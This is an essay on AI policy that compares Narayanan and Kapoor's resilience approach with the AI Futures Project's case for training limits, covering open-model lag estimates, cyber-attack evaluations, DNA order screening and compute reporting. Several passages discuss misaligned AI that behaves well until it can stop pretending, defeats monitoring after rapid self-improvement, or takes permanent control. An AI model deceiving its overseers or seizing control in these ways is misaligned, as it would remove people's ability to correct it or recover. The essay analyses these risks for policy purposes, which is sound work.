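Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against caps, licences and export controls. Their arguments are not a strong objection to making developers report large training runs, because reporting doesn't limit who may build a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also include transparency rules among their no-regret policies, though they doubt that governments can keep monitoring data centres as training gets cheaper.

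In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may sell. The two consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They call chip export controls modest because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods.

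However, they doubt that export controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They see no AI equivalent of enriched uranium, which is required for nuclear weapons and very hard to obtain. They say publicly available models are "at most a few months" behind the most advanced ones. If restricting access gains only that much time, preparing for the arrival of those capabilities is more urgent. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the publication of research.

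### How many months restriction gains

Researchers can check the claim about timing by finding out when a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, first matched the best open model's score. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. It had earlier estimated three months, so there is little sign that the gap in general capability is closing.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from February, and about as well on the simulated attacks as one from November 2025.

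Three later estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of capability.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open model |
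|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

So "at most a few months" is about right for general capability and somewhat low for hacking. AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities, so the figures don't show how long restrictions would delay help with making biological weapons.

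The lag is also an imperfect measure of what restrictions achieve. All these estimates come from a period when export controls were already in place, so they can't show how large the gap would be with stricter controls or none. They also measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a rule that delayed public release could gain more time than the table suggests.

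Averages can hide important differences too. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI testing, and AISI tested a newer open model, Kimi K3, in a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker doesn't need to succeed every time. If that success rate held, someone who attacked ten similar networks would have about a 65% chance of completing the attack at least once. However, one success is weak evidence for a rate, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

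A free model can still be expensive to run. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's large data-centre chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 40 on a general index where the top score was about 63. So chips are a physical bottleneck to some extent, even for people who only use models. A criminal with one graphics card is more than a few months behind the best models, but could rent eight chips.

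### Whether a few months are worth having

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that progress in open models has made it pointless to argue about restricting access. (Mythos is an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities.) AISI instead describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards.

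The value of that time depends on how quickly defenders can work. Suppose a software company with early access to a powerful model can fix half of its remaining serious flaws every two months. After four months a quarter of the flaws would remain, and after seven months about 9%. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old software would finish only a sixth of the work in four months. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, makes a similar point in The Next Web, saying that hospitals can't adapt as quickly as ransomware criminals, who can change their tactics in a week.

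Anthropic has already tried this approach. It limited access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and expected many other companies to build comparable models within six to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies lack the capacity to defend themselves. They also accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, so their position leaves room for short delays, as long as governments use them to strengthen defences.

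### Harm that allows no recovery

The open-model lag matters less for misalignment if companies' own systems become dangerous long before open models do, as the AI Futures Project expects. In that case, a four-month lag means the leading company could pause for roughly four months before open models caught up, but it doesn't mean everyone else would be safe for that long.

Misalignment also poses a problem for resilience itself, which depends on people being able to recover. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, and the survivors of a pandemic can prepare better for the next one. But if AI systems took permanent control, nobody could recover or apply the lesson, so a policy that made recovery faster would be useless. The AI Futures Project wants to be ready for a world in which people get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk.

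Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, since many of their defences are meant to prevent harm. Better cybersecurity and power grid protection would obstruct a misaligned system as well as a human attacker. They also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending. They treat this as an engineering problem and think developers have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals.

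The AI Futures Project thinks this works only against opponents of limited ability. Ordinary security measures, such as good passwords, stop most criminals but not a determned foreign intelligence service. An organisation facing such an opponent also has to make sure that its own staff aren't secretly working for the other side. The equivalent for AI is solving alignment. If the attackers' and the defenders' AI systems are all misaligned, the AI Futures Project sees no defence, though it thinks one might exist if only some of them are.

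This argument also counts against one of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret". If governments encourage hospitals and power companies to defend themselves with AI, and that AI turns out to be misaligned, the policy will have put it where it can do the most damage. The Hugging Face break-in is another reason to doubt that gradual trust is enough, because it happened during a test.

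The disagreement is partly about timing. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and similar controls are useful while AI systems are close to human ability, because they give people time to find something better. But it expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, after which those controls would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the prediction of such a sudden acceleration. Resilience therefore looks robust to someone who expects AI to stay near human level for a long time, but anyone who expects AI to far exceed that level soon has much less reason to rely on resilience and more reason to want a limit on training.

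### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening DNA orders shows what a resilience measure can do under each framing. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening because an AI system's advice isn't enough to carry out a biological attack, which also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill.

Under a screening rule, a company that makes DNA to order would compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and check the customer's identity. If the sequence matched, a specialist would review the order and could refuse it or alert the authorities. The rule would apply whether the customer had learned what to order from an open model, a closed model or a textbook.

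The result depends heavily on how many suppliers take part. If 90% of them screen their orders and screening catches 95% of dangerous requests, an attacker who chooses a supplier at random has about an 86% chance of failing. But an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid the check by ordering from one of them. The rule therefore has to cover nearly all suppliers, including those abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same kind of enforcement problem in nonproliferation. An attacker might also split an order among several companies or alter the sequence so that it no longer matches the list.

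Screening also restricts access, but to dangerous biological material instead of AI. It has an advantage over restrictions on AI because the material has to reach the attacker physically, whereas anyone can copy a model.

The table sets screening beside the earlier assessment of reporting large training runs, on the same assumptions.

| | Screening DNA orders | Reporting large training runs |
|---|---|---|
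| Misuse | Helps against biological attacks, whichever AI the attacker used | Helps a little |
| Accident | Might stop a laboratory's AI system from ordering something dangerous by mistake | Does almost nothing |
| Misalignment | Blocks one route, unless the system can get around the check | Helps if someone can stop a run |
| Structural risk | Does almost nothing | Helps, or backfires if information leaks |
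| If training gets much cheaper | Keeps working | Misses more of the dangerous models |

Screening meets the standard in premise 2, though not by much. It clearly helps against misuse, helps somewhat against misalignment, and is unlikely to do serious harm under the other framings. Its main limit is that it only protects against attacks that require DNA, so it wouldn't stop a hacker from attacking a power grid. Most resilience measures are similarly narrow, so a government that wanted protection against many types of harm would have to combine screening with other specialised defences, much as it could split its budget in the worked example.

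### Competing for money and attention

Compute visibility and resilience probably don't compete much for money. A small agency could run a reporting rule because the rule covers few companies. Resilience involves work at thousands of hospitals, schools, power companies and laboratories, and the money saved by abolishing the reporting agency would pay for very little of it. A worldwide system of chip inspectors would cost far more and could compete seriously with resilience for funds.

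Competition for political attention is more likely. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments find restrictions tempting because the US president can impose some without Congress, and because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. A government could easily impose restrictions and then treat the problem as solved. None of the four bills described earlier was about helping hospitals or power companies defend themselves.

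But Kapoor and Narayanan note that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency or audits, which both sides of the debate support. If even those measures stalled, the main obstacle to resilience may be slow lawmaking in general, which dropping compute rules would do little to fix.

The two approaches can also support each other. Early warning systems are among the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret", and a register of large training runs could be part of one. Suppose a developer reports a run four months before it releases the model, and an equally capable open model appears four months after that. Defenders who learn of the run from the register have eight months to prepare for the open model instead of four. Government testers could examine the first model before release, and if it was good at designing dangerous sequences, DNA suppliers could update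 their lists. If it found new software flaws, hospitals could receive the fixes first.

This would make the main weakness of compute rules less serious. Governments will learn less from the register as training gets cheaper, but hospitals will keep the repairs and DNA suppliers will keep their improved lists. A government that uses the register to build defences loses less when the register stops working than one that relies on it to prevent dangerous models from existing.

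Both camps could support much of this combination, as their joint text suggests. The AI Futures Project considers Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". But the two approaches conflict over open models and limits on training. A government can't encourage the open release of powerful models while trying to control who has them. It can postpone that choice by starting with reporting and defences, but people who expect superintelligence within a few years will want someone to have the power to stop a training run before it arrives.
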